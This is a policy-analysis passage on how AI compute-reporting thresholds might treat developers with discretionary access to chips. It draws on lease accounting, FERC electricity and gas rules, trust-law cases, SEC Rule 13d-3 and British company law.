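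In another example, the supplier has the kind of discretion that a compute owner might keep. A coffee company rents a fixed amount of space in an airport, and the airport may move the company to a different spot at any time. The company sells from a portable kiosk, and the airport has plenty of other suitable space. The airport would also benefit from rearranging its boarding areas as its needs change. Its right of substitution is therefore substantive, and the coffee company has no lease.

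A similar right in a shopping centre leads to the opposite result. The landlord may move a shop to another unit but must pay the cost, and would gain only if a major new tenant wanted a large space at a high enough rent, which is unlikely at the start of the contract. The landlord's right is contractually valid, but it doesn't count under the standard, so the shopkeeper has a lease.

In the worked case, the developer directs the use of the 40,000 chips because it chooses the training job, the data and the settings. It also gets nearly all the benefit of those chips while it has them, but only a fifth of the benefit of the whole cluster. Whether it has an identified asset depends on how easily the owner could move the job. The owner has 160,000 other chips on the same network, and the developer regularly saves a copy of its model. If the owner can restart the job elsewhere from the last copy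 and lose little work, the owner's position is close to that of the airport.

The result would be different if the move were expensive. In one of the IFRS Foundation's examples, an aircraft's owner may replace it at any time, but the replacement must meet the customer's detailed specifications. Refitting another plane would cost so much that the owner isn't expected to gain from the swap, so the customer has a lease. A developer might be in the same position if it needed chips with unusual cabling that the owner would have to rebuild elsewhere.

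But discretionary access involves more than substitution, because the airport still has to give the coffee company some space, while the owner in the worked case can take back the chips without replacing them. The developer can direct the chips now but has no right to keep doing so. Under IFRS 16, if only the supplier can end a contract early, the lease term still covers the full period because the customer is still bound. If both sides can each end it without the other's consent and without a significant penalty, no enforceable lease remains beyond that point. A developer that can return its chips at any time, and whose supplier can reclaim them at any time, would therefore have a very short lease or none.

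Either way, the accounting test wouldn't put the developer over the cluster threshold, because at most it would treat the developer as leasing its 40,000 chips.

### Control of power plants

American electricity regulators face a similar problem with power plants. One company may own a plant, another may operate it and a third may decide when it runs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales across most of the United States. It lets companies sell at market prices instead of regulated rates only if they lack market power, which is the ability to raise prices by, for example, holding back supply. FERC judges this partly by a company's share of the market's generating capacity, so it needs to know who controls each plant.

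Under Order No. 697 (2007), FERC attributes capacity to the company that controls it and presumes that this is the owner unless a contract has transferred control to someone else. FERC considers all the circumstances of each arrangement, having decided against a list of contract terms that would settle the matter automatically. The central question is whether a company can affect the capacity's ability to reach the market.

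Under a tolling agreement, the buyer supplies a power plant's fuel, takes its electricity, and pays the owner a fee for the conversion. If the buyer also decides when the plant runs, it can keep the electricity off the market, and the capacity may count as the buyer's even though the owner's staff operate the plant. The equivalent for compute would be a contract under which the developer decides what every chip does and the owner only keeps the machines working.

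FERC also requires a seller to state which company it thinks controls a plant, and the seller should seek a letter of concurrence from the other companies involved. If they disagree, FERC can ask for the contracts and decide for itself. A regulator that collected reports on computing clusters could use the same procedure to stop an owner and a developer from each assuming that the other would report.

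Order No. 816 (2015) changed part of this system by requiring sellers to count power they bought under long-term firm contracts as their own if they had also reserved long-term transmission for it, whether or not they controlled the plant. A developer with discretionary access has no firm right to compute, so the change would not affect it.

Under Order No. 697's approach, the worked case would start with the presumption that the owner controls all 200,000 chips. The developer's contract does little to rebut that presumption. The developer could keep its 40,000 chips from everyone else by leaving them idle, but the owner could then take them back. The owner can also withhold any chip from the developer, which has no comparable power over the owner. FERC's approach would most likely attribute the whole cluster to the owner, including the chips the developer is using.

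### When the owner's discretion exists only on paper

Suppose the contract remains the same, but the developer is the site's only customer and has used all 200,000 chips for two years. The owner may still reduce or refuse access as it chooses, but it has never done so and has no AI projects of its own. If the capacity counts as the developer's, the developer now has 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the cluster threshold.

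In property law, the developer may have possession even if the provider can end its access at any time. A tenant at will occupies land under an arrangement that either side may end at any time, but until then the tenant has possession and can keep strangers out. The sole customer of a site looks more like this tenant than like a hotel guest, especially if it also decides who may enter the building and what software the machines run. If the owner's engineers retain full access and can start other jobs whenever they like, the developer's claim to exclusive possession is weaker.

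The lease standard is harder to apply because it is unclear whether the developer has a right to nearly all the benefits of the chips or has merely received them so far. The other conditions appear to be met. The owner has no other cluster to offer, so the contract is implicitly about this one. The IFRS Foundation treats a shirt factory the same way when the supplier can fill an order only from that factory. The developer also directs the use of the chips.

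Being the only customer isn't enough to have a lease. In one example, a customer buys everything a power plant produces for three years, but the contract fixes the quantity and timing in advance. The customer has no lease because it has no decisions to make about the plant. In another example, the customer has a lease. It buys all the power for ten years and tells the supplier how much to produce and when, and the supplier can't use the plant for anyone else.

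The developer gives the same kind of instructions as the customer with the ten-year contract, but its supplier can also serve others. In the shirt factory example, the supplier's freedom to use its spare capacity for other customers is enough to show that the buyer lacks control. On a strict reading of the standard, the developer would therefore not have a lease of the cluster, even if the cluster has never had another customer.

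The standard disregards a supplier's right to substitute an asset if the supplier isn't likely to gain from using that right, as with the shopping-centre landlord's right to move the shop. One could argue that the owner's discretion to refuse the site's only customer should be disregarded too, because refusing would cost the owner all its income. This would extend the rule from substituting an asset to withdrawing it altogether. The extension seems sensible for a compute rule, provided the regulator considers what else the owner could do with the chips. When chips are scarce, the owner may easily find another customer willing to pay more, and its discretion is then worth a great deal even if it has never used it.

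Grant Thornton's *IFRS 16 definition of a lease* explains that a customer needn't search exhaustively for a supplier's right to substitute the asset. If the customer can't readily tell whether the supplier has a substantive right, it may conclude that there is none, which makes the contract more likely to be a lease. A reporting rule could treat doubts about an owner's discretion the same way, so that a developer who is unsure counts the chips. Developers will often be unsure, because they usually can't see the owner's other offers.

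Under FERC's approach, the owner would probably still be treated as having control in this variant. The presumption favours that result, and the contract expressly preserves the owner's power to withhold the chips. The two years without a refusal would be relevant, but so would the owner's continuing ability to refuse. The result could change if the developer had lent the owner the money to build the site and could demand immediate repayment if it lost access. The owner might then be unable to refuse without going bankrupt, and there would be a serious case for attributing control to the developer.

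### What the borrowed tests were for

The developer in this variant probably possesses the cluster, but it probably does not lease it under a strict reading of IFRS 16 or control it in FERC's sense. The answers differ largely because the accounting and electricity rules serve purposes unrelated to a company's ability to train a model.

IFRS 16 requires companies to show investors which assets they have the right to use and what they must pay for them. If a developer can lose its chips tomorrow and has no obligation to pay for them beyond that, leaving them off the balance sheet does not mislead investors. But it would mislead a government that wants to know who can train a frontier model, because the developer could begin a run on all 200,000 chips at once and pass 10^26 operations in 17 days.

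Free and short-term access raises the same problem. A lease requires something in exchange, so a subsidiary that pays its parent nothing for idle chips doesn't have one, even though the chips would train the same model if it paid. The standard also lets companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet. That reasonably saves accountants some work, but the developer in the worked case needed only 86 days to pass the training threshold with 40,000 chips.

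FERC's rules address the danger that a company with market power will keep electricity from people who need it, so the power to withhold a plant is a good reason to count its capacity. With AI training, the government is mainly worried about what someone does with the chips. In an emergency, it would be useful to know which owner could stop a training run, but a developer can still train a dangerous model while the owner leaves the chips in place.

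FERC also uses attribution to calculate market shares, so counting the same capacity twice could distort the result. Double counting is less of a problem for a list of companies able to train a large model, since a cluster's owner and its customer might both belong on it. Presuming that owners have control would still be useful in a cluster rule, because every cluster has an owner and the government could always require that company to report. But if the rule also adopted FERC's test for rebutting the presumption, a developer could train on a cluster above the threshold for years without having to report it, so long as its contract let the owner turn it away.

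## Beneficial ownership and the discretionary beneficiary

People sometimes arrange to enjoy a house or shares without being the registered owner, and courts and regulators have long had to decide when to treat such property as theirs anyway. Much of this law uses the word "beneficial". The AI reporting triggers don't use it, but legislators who wanted to cover developers with discretionary access might well borrow it. The word has two meanings, which can apply to different people.

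A beneficial interest is a property right. If Anna holds a house on trust for Ben, Anna is the registered owner, but Ben is entitled to the rent and can go to court if Anna keeps it. Beneficial ownership, as disclosure laws use the phrase, is a reporting status that determines who must tell a regulator about an asset. It often depends on power over the asset. A fund manager who votes and sells her clients' shares can be the beneficial owner of those shares for reporting purposes even though the clients receive all the profit.

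### A right to be considered

A settlor creates a trust by handing property to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries. The settlor can fix each beneficiary's share in advance or, in a discretionary trust, name a group, such as children and grandchildren, and leave the trustees to decide who receives how much and when. Many settlors also write the trustees a non-binding letter of wishes. According to the English judgment in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, this combination lets the trustees respond to events the settlor didn't foresee and lets the settlor be frank about relatives in a confidential letter.

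The owner in the worked case might write the developer a similar letter, saying that it expects to release 40,000 chips for the next quarter. The developer could plan around the letter but couldn't enforce it.

*Gartside v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, a House of Lords decision from December 1967, is the leading English case on what a discretionary beneficiary has. It concerned estate duty (a tax on death) on money advanced to a man's sons before he died. The result depended on whether people who might receive income from a trust had an interest "in possession" in its fund. Lord Reid thought this had to mean a right to claim something now. Someone entitled to all of a fund's income has such a right even in a year when the fund earns nothing. But a discretionary beneficiary can only require the trustees to consider paying. If they do pay, Lord Reid said, "you get it only because the trustees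 have decided to give it to you".

Since *Gartside*, lawyers have widely accepted that a discretionary beneficiary has no property right in the trust's assets, according to vLex's *Rights Of A Discretionary Beneficiary And Liabilities Of The Trustee*. The developer in the worked case is in an even weaker position before any chips are released. Trustees must at least consider the beneficiaries and act honestly, and a court can intervene if they don't, but a compute provider with sole discretion normally owes its customer no such duty and may ignore the developer's request.

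The comparison with a trust is less exact once the owner lets the developer use some chips. A beneficiary owns the money a trust pays out, but the developer never owns the chips and may lose them the next day. The completed computation is closer to a payment from the trust, because the owner can take back the chips but not the operations. On this reading, the developer has received the 1.05 × 10^26 operations of the finished run, and the rest of the cluster is like the money still in the trust, which a beneficiary can only hope to receive. Training-run thresholds already count only the operations used in the run, not the rest of the cluster's capacity.

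### Powers that amount to ownership

If a beneficiary can only hope to receive money from a trust, the beneficiary's creditors or former spouse usually can't take the fund. This makes discretionary trusts attractive to people who expect claims against them. Some of them give their property away on paper but keep the power to take it back, and courts have treated such property as still theirs.

One of them was Paul Webb, a New Zealand businessman whose case reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the Cook Islands. According to its judgment, *Webb v Webb* (2020), he set up a trust a week after his wedding in December 2005. The trust acquired property in the Cook Islands, including the house where the family later lived. Webb was the settlor, the original sole trustee and the "consultant", who could dismiss the trustee without giving reasons. The beneficiaries were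 Webb and his son. When Webb and his wife separated in 2016, she claimed a share of the assets, and he replied that they belonged to the trust.

The trust deed allowed Webb, as settlor, to name himself the sole beneficiary at any time. He owed nobody a duty when using this power, because he held it as settlor, not as trustee. Lord Kitchin concluded that Webb's rights were "indistinguishable from ownership", and his wife received the house. Webb could also use his powers as trustee to pay himself the whole fund, but Lord Kitchin treated those powers differently. A trustee must use them consistently with his duties to the other beneficiaries, even if the deed permits conflicts of interest.

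The Cook Islands Court of Appeal had asked what would have happened if Webb had tried to take the property back. If he had needed the agreement of "a truly independent person", or if an enforceable duty had prevented him, he would count as having given the property up. A regulator could similarly ask what would happen if a developer tried to get more chips. In the worked case, the developer needs the agreement of the owner, who is independent, so the unreleased chips are not the developer's.

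A power can be treated as equivalent to ownership even if its holder has not used it. The Privy Council relied on its own 2011 decision about a Mr Demirel, who had set up two trusts in the Cayman Islands and kept the power to revoke them. His only choice was whether to use the power in his own favour. The judges in that case therefore treated the power as equivalent to ownership and held that a court could make him hand it over to receivers acting for a creditor.

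The Pugachev case involved a less direct power. Sergei Pugachev founded a Russian bank that later failed, and the claimants said he had misappropriated money and put some of it into five New Zealand trusts. The trusts' assets included two London properties and a Caribbean holiday home. He was a discretionary beneficiary and the protector, a person with powers to direct or control the trustees. Many offshore trusts have a protector but few UK ones do, as the Privy Council's *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026) notes.

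Pugachev could block the trustees' decisions by refusing his consent. He could also dismiss them "with or without cause" and ensure that the property passed to their successors, according to Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts*. He didn't need a power to pay himself, because he could keep replacing trustees until he found some who would pay him. In 2017, the English judge Colin Birss held that Pugachev could use these powers "freely for his own benefit", as IFC Review's *Settlor reserved powers after Pugachev* quotes. Birss therefore treated the trusts as bare trusts, in which the trustees merely hold property for its true owner.

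This reasoning depended on the powers being personal. A protector with fiduciary powers must use them for all the beneficiaries, so he can't dismiss a trustee simply for refusing him money. McDermott's *Balance of Power* treats the distinction between personal and fiduciary powers as a deciding factor in these cases. Birss also concluded, in the alternative, that if the deeds did impose fiduciary duties on Pugachev, the trusts were shams, because nobody had meant the deeds to be taken at face value.

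Not all lawyers accept these decisions. *More about illusory trusts* argues that the judges in *Webb* went beyond the New Zealand case they claimed to follow. Paul Adams, a barrister who examines the policy behind Birss's bare-trust analysis in *Pugachev five years on*, reports that later courts haven't widely adopted it. But these judgments took property from trustees and gave it to a spouse or creditors, whereas a duty to report a cluster takes no property from anyone. A legislator could therefore borrow the reasoning for reporting rules even if courts become more cautious about it in property disputes.

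### Control without a formal power

A person can also control property informally, through trustees who do as they are told. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *JSC VTB Bank v Zeno Alois Meier* (2020) describes a Russian businessman, Pavel Skurikhin, who owed a bank about £13.4 million. Three Italian properties worth about €17 million belonged to an English partnership, whose members held their interests for a foundation in Liechtenstein. Skurikhin was only a discretionary beneficiary of the foundation.

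In 2015, a deputy High Court judge accepted that such assets could count as a debtor's if the debtor had a legal right to demand them, or controlled them in practice while the trustees exercised "no genuine discretion". The judge found it more likely than not that Skurikhin met one of these conditions. His family appeared to use the properties rent-free, and an expert on Liechtenstein law thought he could probably instruct the foundation's board. Neither the foundation nor Skurikhin had produced evidence to the contrary.

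Two years later, the foundation formally excluded Skurikhin as a beneficiary, so on paper he no longer had even a hope of payment. Another judge found that the board had backdated the resolution excluding him and that he had controlled the foundation throughout.

The developer in the worked case isn't in Skurikhin's position, because the owner really decides how many chips to release. The sole customer that has used all 200,000 chips for two years is a harder case. If the owner has considered each request and granted it because the customer pays well, it has exercised genuine discretion each time. If its staff simply approve whatever the customer asks for, and would do so even if someone else offered more, the owner has discretion only formally. The usage record would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would need to see the owner's correspondence and any other offers it received.

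### Property in an Australian divorce

The same facts can produce a different answer under a law with a different purpose. In *Kennon v Spry*, the High Court of Australia (2008) had to divide a divorcing couple's property under the Family Law Act. The husband, Dr Spry, controlled a family trust and had removed himself as a beneficiary. His wife could benefit from the trust only while married to him, and he had also tried to exclude her, as Supercentral's *Latest Trust Case Undermines Discretionary Trust Protections* explains. He argued that the trust's assets therefore no longer belonged to the couple.

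The judges looked at the position before the divorce and before Dr Spry's changes. At that time, Mrs Spry had a right to proper administration of the trust and to be considered as a beneficiary, much like the right in *Gartside*. Her husband had the power to give her everything in the trust. The High Court of Australia held that her right and his power were property of the parties to the marriage, and Dr Spry had to pay his former wife more than $2 million.

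The statute explains much of the difference from *Gartside*. One of the judgments, quoted in Page Provan's *High Court case*, reads "property" widely to suit the aims of family law. The barrister Peter Hannan (2010), in an article also titled *Kennon v Spry*, regards the majority's reasoning as extending the law. Mondaq's *Beneficiary Rights In Discretionary Trusts* (2022) summarises the result as a two-part test under which a spouse must have both effective control of the trust and a right as a beneficiary.

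A court could likewise read "possession" broadly to suit the aims of a compute rule. That still wouldn't attribute the whole cluster to the developer in the worked case, which can only hope to receive chips and doesn't control their allocation. The decision is more relevant to companies in one corporate group. Suppose a parent controls both a subsidiary and a separate company that owns the chips. The subsidiary may have no right to the chips, but the parent can give it all of them. If a rule counts the group's compute together, the subsidiary's lack of any right doesn't matter.

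### From property to disclosure

A court can also require someone to disclose property without first deciding that he owns it. Before the 2017 trial, Pugachev responded to a freezing order by disclosing only that he was a discretionary beneficiary of five New Zealand trusts. Although he might have turned out to own none of the trusts' assets, the Court of Appeal held that it could order him to give details of the trusts and those assets, as WLR Daily's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and another v Pugachev* (2015) records.

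The version of England's standard freezing order used against Skurikhin covered any asset he had the power to dispose of or deal with as if it were his own. It treated him as having that power if someone else held the asset "in accordance with his direct or indirect instruction". A compute rule could similarly count chips as a developer's if their owner allocates them on the developer's instructions.

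US securities law goes further and makes power over an asset the usual test for reporting it. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares generally has to file a report. Rule 13d-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a beneficial owner as anyone who, directly or indirectly, has or shares one of two powers:

- voting power, meaning the power to vote the shares or direct how someone else votes them;
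- investment power, meaning the power to sell the shares or direct their sale.

For reporting purposes, anyone with the power to decide how shares are voted or when they are sold is a beneficial owner, whether that power comes from a contract, an understanding, a relationship or anything else. Several people can be beneficial owners of the same shares, and the right to dividends isn't part of the test. If the trustees of a discretionary trust decide how to vote and when to sell its shares, they are the beneficial owners. The beneficiaries aren't, although only they can profit. This is nearly the reverse of how trust law uses the term.

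For chips, the closest equivalent of voting is deciding what they compute, and the closest equivalent of selling is deciding who gets to use them. In the worked case, the developer decides what its 40,000 chips compute, while the owner decides who gets to use each of the 200,000. An adapted rule would therefore count 200,000 chips for the owner and 40,000 for the developer, which would again put the developer below the cluster threshold.

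The owner's power to take the chips back wouldn't change the developer's figure. A client can often dismiss a fund manager at short notice, but the manager still reports the shares she has power over today. The client may have to report them too, because Rule 13d-3 also covers someone who can regain power over shares by revoking a discretionary account. Of the borrowed tests, this one fits discretionary access best because it counts the chips a developer is using now without treating their owner as having lost control of them.

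### The 60-day rule

Rule 13d-3 also counts shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days, such as through an option, a convertible bond or a power to revoke a trust. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor owns 4 million and can buy 2 million new ones next month. The rule adds the new shares to the investor's holding and, for that investor only, to the company's total. The investor therefore reports 6 million out of 102 million, or 5.9%, and is over the 5% threshold before buying any of the new shares. If the investor acquires the option in order to influence control of the company, the shares count immediately, even if the option can't be used for a year.

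The 60-day rule requires a right to acquire the shares, and even a reasonable expectation isn't enough. On the usual reading, which SEC staff share, the shares also don't count while the right depends on a material event outside the holder's control, such as a regulator's approval. A condition that the holder can satisfy alone, such as paying the price or giving notice, doesn't stop the shares from counting. British law on company ownership makes a similar distinction.

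The rule treats lenders in much the same way. A bank that takes shares as security for an ordinary loan becomes their beneficial owner only after it has taken the formal steps needed to declare a default and has decided to use its power to vote or sell the shares. A rule modelled on this one could similarly treat a developer that had lent money to the chips' owner with the chips as security.

In the worked case, someone else decides whether the developer gets the 160,000 unreleased chips. The developer has no right to acquire them within 60 days or at any other time, so the 60-day rule would add nothing to its total. If the developer could instead demand 80,000 more chips on 30 days' notice, its total would rise to 120,000 and exceed the cluster threshold, even if it never gave notice.

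Sixty days is a sensible period for shares, because a shareholder can gain influence over a company as soon as a purchase is complete. It could be too short for compute, since developers plan large training runs many months ahead. The BIS draft covered runs and clusters planned for the next six months. A legislator who adopted the structure of Rule 13d-3 would have to choose a period based on how long a run takes to prepare.

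### Schemes to avoid reporting

A person can try to avoid the 60-day rule by replacing rights with expectations. Rule 13d-3 therefore has an anti-evasion provision, which treats a person as the beneficial owner if they use a trust, proxy, contract or other device to shed beneficial ownership, or to prevent it from arising, as part of a plan or scheme to evade reporting.

The best-known dispute over this provision involved CSX, an American railway company, and The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a British hedge fund. TCI entered into total-return swaps with banks, which paid TCI if CSX's share price rose and received payments from TCI if it fell. The swaps gave TCI no right to shares or votes, but banks usually protect themselves in such deals by buying matching shares. In 2008, the federal judge Lewis Kaplan found that TCI had used the swaps to avoid disclosing its position, and he treated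 the fund as the beneficial owner of the shares the banks had bought.

SEC staff had advised the court to read the provision more narrowly. They thought that a "plan or scheme to evade" generally required an intent to create a false appearance, and that wanting to avoid disclosure wasn't enough by itself. The judges on the federal appeals court were divided, and in 2011 they left the question open.

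TCI's position resembles that of a developer with discretionary access. Neither has a right to the asset, but each may have good commercial reasons to expect the other side to make it available. Suppose the developer in the worked case was offered a firm contract for 120,000 chips but asked for discretionary access at the same price to avoid reporting. If the owner also promised privately never to refuse, the written contract would create a false appearance, and even the narrower reading would cover the arrangement.

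The case would be closer if the owner made no promise and really could refuse. The developer's motive might be enough to attribute the compute to it under Kaplan's approach, but probably not under the SEC staff's narrower reading. The narrower reading seems better for compute. A developer that accepts a real risk of losing its chips has given up secure access to them, and its training run is still reportable if it passes 10^26 operations. If legislators find that real discretion makes the cluster threshold too easy to avoid, they can count discretionary capacity explicitly, so that no one has to prove motive.

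### Replacing whoever allocates the chips

Suppose the owner in the worked case is an investment company that leaves a manager alone to decide which customers get chips, and the developer has no right to any. As in the Pugachev case, the answer depends on who can dismiss the manager and for what purpose.

| Developer's power over the manager | Chips counted under the trust cases | Chips counted under an adapted Rule 13d-3 |
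|---|---|---|
| None; the manager has released 40,000 chips | 0 | 40,000 |
| May dismiss the manager for fraud, but the owner chooses the successor | 0 | 40,000 |
| May replace the manager, but only with the owner's agreement | 0 | 40,000 |
| May replace the manager at any time with anyone it likes | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| None on paper, but the manager follows its instructions in practice | 200,000 | 200,000 |

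These figures are inferences, since none of the cases concerned chips. They also assume that a new manager would be free to give the developer the whole cluster. If every manager owed the owner's investors an enforceable duty to seek the best price, the developer couldn't get the chips just by appointing a friendly manager. In the last two rows, the developer is over the cluster threshold. Even if other customers were using most of the chips at the time, that wouldn't prevent attribution if the manager could remove them whenever the developer asked.

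The two approaches differ on the 40,000 chips already released. Under the trust cases, the developer would need the power to obtain the chips regardless of what anyone else wants, and it lacks that power while the owner can take them back. Under Rule 13d-3, it needs only power over the chips today, which it has. Current power is the more useful test for a rule meant to identify companies that can train large models.

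Some developers would be unsure whether they had this kind of power. Securities law lets a person report shares while stating that the report is not an admission of beneficial ownership. A compute rule could let developers do the same. The regulator would get the information, and the developer would not have to concede a point that might matter in a contract or tax dispute.

### Whoever keeps the weights

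One could argue that the developer who keeps a model's trained weights is the real beneficiary of the cluster and should report it, whoever controlled the chips. The weights are the valuable product of training, and a government worried about dangerous models has good reason to know who has them. This test would also be hard to avoid through a discretion clause, because the developer keeps the weights even if the cluster's owner takes back every chip.

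But weights are poor evidence of the cluster that produced them. The run in the worked case used 40,000 chips for 90 days. All 200,000 chips could have produced an equivalent model in 18 days at the same utilisation. On day 91 the developer still has the weights but may have no chips, so a cluster report from it would describe hardware it can no longer use. The rule would also miss a developer that used a huge cluster but abandoned the run before it had a useful model.

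It is also hard to say who benefits. The compute provider may earn rent from the cluster. A company that buys the weights benefits from them, as does anyone who downloads published weights. Trust law doesn't treat receiving a benefit as owning its source, and profit is irrelevant under Rule 13d-3. The lease standard considers economic benefits, but only together with the right to direct the asset's use.

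The training-run trigger is a better way to find out about weights, because under that trigger BIS could have asked its planned questions about weights without attributing the cluster to anyone.

Keeping the weights can still be evidence of control. The rent-free use of the Italian properties helped persuade the judge in Skurikhin's case, although he also relied on the lawyer's opinion, the missing documents and other facts. If one company kept the weights of every large model trained on a cluster over two years, a regulator would have good reason to ask who really decided how the cluster's owner allocated the chips.

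## Firm, conditional and interruptible access

Outsiders often can't tell who really decides how a cluster's owner allocates its chips. It is easier to work out from the developer's contract what the developer could demand. Firm access gives the developer an enforceable right to capacity, while discretionary access gives it none. Interruptible and conditional access fall in between. Interruptible access lasts until the compute provider takes the chips back under the contract. Conditional access lets the developer demand capacity only if something else happens first, such as another customer leaving.

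These grades apply to blocks of chips, not to customers. A developer may have a firm contract for 20,000 chips, use another 30,000 in the same building at the owner's discretion, and train one model on all 50,000.

### What the contracts provide

CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out AI chips, sells firm capacity on a large scale. Its *2025 Annual Report* puts expected revenue from signed contracts at $66.8 billion, up from $15 billion, and their average length at five years, up from four. Long capacity contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips.

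A customer with a firm contract, even a five-year one, may not have any chips yet. CoreWeave's contracts generally start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the promised capacity. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power but just over 850 megawatts of active power. It also cautioned that the $66.8 billion depended on its delivering the capacity and keeping it available. Anyone drafting a cluster rule that counts firm contracts would have to decide whether to count chips before delivery.

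Firm contracts usually have exceptions too. The compute provider can typically suspend a customer that doesn't pay or that endangers other customers' security, and a customer that loses time to an outage may get only a credit on a later bill. These exceptions don't make the access discretionary, because the provider still needs a reason allowed under the contract. A provider's right to move the job to other machines doesn't make access discretionary either, since the developer still gets the number of chips it was promised.

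The notice period for spot instances matters fairly little for training if the developer saves its model regularly. Two minutes' notice, for example, may be too short to save a very large model, but a developer that saves a copy every hour would lose only half an hour of work on average per interruption. With one interruption a day, that would waste about 2% of the run. The greater risk is that no spare machines are available afterwards, which a notice period doesn't prevent.

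Nvidia, the chip designer, has conditional access to compute under an agreement with CoreWeave. Until 2032, it must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia can presumably use whatever it has to pay for, but it can't make the other customers leave their chips idle, so the amount of compute it gets could be large one month and zero the next. A regulator could infer very little about Nvidia's capacity on any particular day from the contract's $6.3 billion value.

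### Conditional rights in British company law

British companies must disclose the people with significant control over them, including anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Some people have rights they can use only in certain circumstances, such as extra votes if the company fails to pay a dividend. Paragraph 22 of Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006*, which Parliament added in 2015, counts such a right while those circumstances last, or if its holder controls whether they arise.

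A right that its holder can normally use still counts while the holder is temporarily unable to use it. But rights that creditors or an administrator (someone appointed to run an insolvent company) can exercise during insolvency proceedings don't count, even while the proceedings last. The same test, without the exception for insolvency, helps determine whether one company is another's subsidiary under Schedule 6 to the *Companies Act 2006*.

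A legislator could adapt paragraph 22 to chips. Suppose the developer in the worked case must count its 40,000 chips, and its contract mentions 80,000 more. If those also count, its total of 120,000 exceeds the cluster threshold.

| Term covering the extra 80,000 chips | Do they count today? |
|---|---|
| The developer gets them if it pays a deposit | Yes, because it can choose to pay |
| The developer gets them if another customer leaves | Only after that customer leaves, and only while its place stays empty |
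| The developer has them, but they are off for two weeks of repairs | Yes |
| The developer has them, but the provider has suspended its account over an unpaid bill | Yes, because the suspension is temporary and the developer can end it by paying |
| The developer is a creditor and can take them over if the provider becomes insolvent | No, even during the insolvency |
| The developer gets them if the owner agrees | Only after the owner agrees, and only while it continues to agree |

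The last row describes discretionary access. Chips count once the owner releases them and stop counting when the owner takes them back. This holds even if the developer has no right until the owner agrees, which would leave nothing for the condition to apply to. In the worked case, the developer therefore counts 40,000 chips, the same figure as under an adapted version of the American securities rule.

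The British rule's exception for insolvency would suit compute badly. It makes sense for keeping temporary caretakers off a list of a company's controllers, but a creditor that takes over a cluster can train a model on it, and a government would want to know about it.

The rule also has no time limit. If the developer could demand 80,000 chips on two years' notice, it would control the only condition on its access, so the chips would arguably count today even though it couldn't train on them until then. The 60-day rule in American securities law avoids this problem, and a compute rule would need a time limit too.

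### Firm and interruptible gas

FERC, the American electricity regulator, also oversees interstate natural gas pipelines. Its rules distinguish firm from interruptible service and specify what each customer can demand.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Firm transportation service*, no other customer has a prior claim on the capacity a firm customer uses. On pipelines that were already selling gas on firm terms in May 1992, firm customers can take gas up to their full entitlement every day without penalty. The pipeline may charge a reservation fee in return, and it doesn't have to accept a new customer if it has no capacity available or would need to build more.

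The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interruptible transportation service* covers customers who use pipeline capacity on which others have a prior claim. They pay no reservation fee, and the pipeline can't require a minimum payment. A firm customer can change its order during the day and displace gas already scheduled for an interruptible customer. In that case, the Code's *Certain Sales and Transportation of Natural Gas* requires the pipeline to give the interruptible customer advance notice and say whether penalties will apply.

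Even an interruptible gas customer has a stronger position than a developer with discretionary access. The pipeline must serve its interruptible customers without undue discrimination, so it can't turn one away just because it prefers another. A chip owner with sole discretion can refuse a developer for that reason, or leave the chips idle.

Payment terms are a better guide to whether a customer has firm access for gas pipelines than for cloud compute. A pipeline can't charge interruptible customers a reservation fee or a minimum bill, so a customer that pays for capacity it doesn't use almost certainly has firm service. No such rule applies to cloud contracts, and Nvidia has agreed to pay for whatever capacity CoreWeave's other customers don't take. A regulator would therefore have to read a cloud contract's access terms as well as its price terms.

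The developer's ability to sell its access may be a more useful sign. Firm gas customers can release their capacity to someone else and may keep the right to recall it. A developer with a firm contract might be able to do something similar if the contract allows. Few buyers would pay much for discretionary access, because it lasts only as long as the owner chooses to provide it.

FERC's reporting rules treat firm and interruptible gas service differently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines*, a pipeline files a quarterly index of its firm customers, which FERC publishes. The index includes each customer's contract dates and the most gas it can send in a day. For interruptible service, the pipeline instead posts the customer's name and the quantity on its own website each day.

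If compute providers filed similar records, the developer in the worked case would not appear in the quarterly index, because the developer has no firm capacity. A daily record of the chips released would show it with 40,000. A government could use the index to see who has secure access to compute, but it would need the daily record to see who could be training a large model that week.

### Plans, intentions and foresight

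The British rule and the gas rules depend on what someone can demand, so the owner's past generosity doesn't matter under them. It matters a great deal when a duty depends on the future, because a developer that has never been refused chips can plan on having them, even though it has no more right to them than a developer that is constantly refused.

The BIS draft covers anyone who "plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run or cluster activity above the thresholds. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would include activities planned until 15 October. A developer can plan a run on chips it has no right to use, just as an employee can plan a holiday that the employer still has to approve.

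The draft doesn't define "plans" or specify how likely the activity has to be. In its explanation in the Federal Register, BIS writes of companies "intending to develop" a model, which seems to refer to the developer's aims. The draft defines "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but the reporting duty doesn't use the word. If BIS had required a report when a company knew that a run would pass the threshold, the owner's record would have mattered more than the developer's aims.

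A developer's intention matters under the state laws, but they don't cover a developer that is still preparing a run. Once training starts, a developer that intends to use more than 10^26 operations could be covered long before it reaches that total.

Intending to do something doesn't require a right to do it, but it usually requires a realistic chance of success. Someone running for a train with a 50% chance of catching it still intends to catch it, while someone holding a lottery ticket only hopes to win. A developer who has prepared a training run and is dealing with a fairly cooperative owner of the compute is more like the person running for the train.

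The EU's test depends less on the developer's aims. The European Commission considers that the two weeks a provider has to give notice can begin before training ends, if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass 10^25 FLOP. The test covers what the provider can foresee as well as what it has foreseen, so a provider couldn't escape it by avoiding awkward questions.

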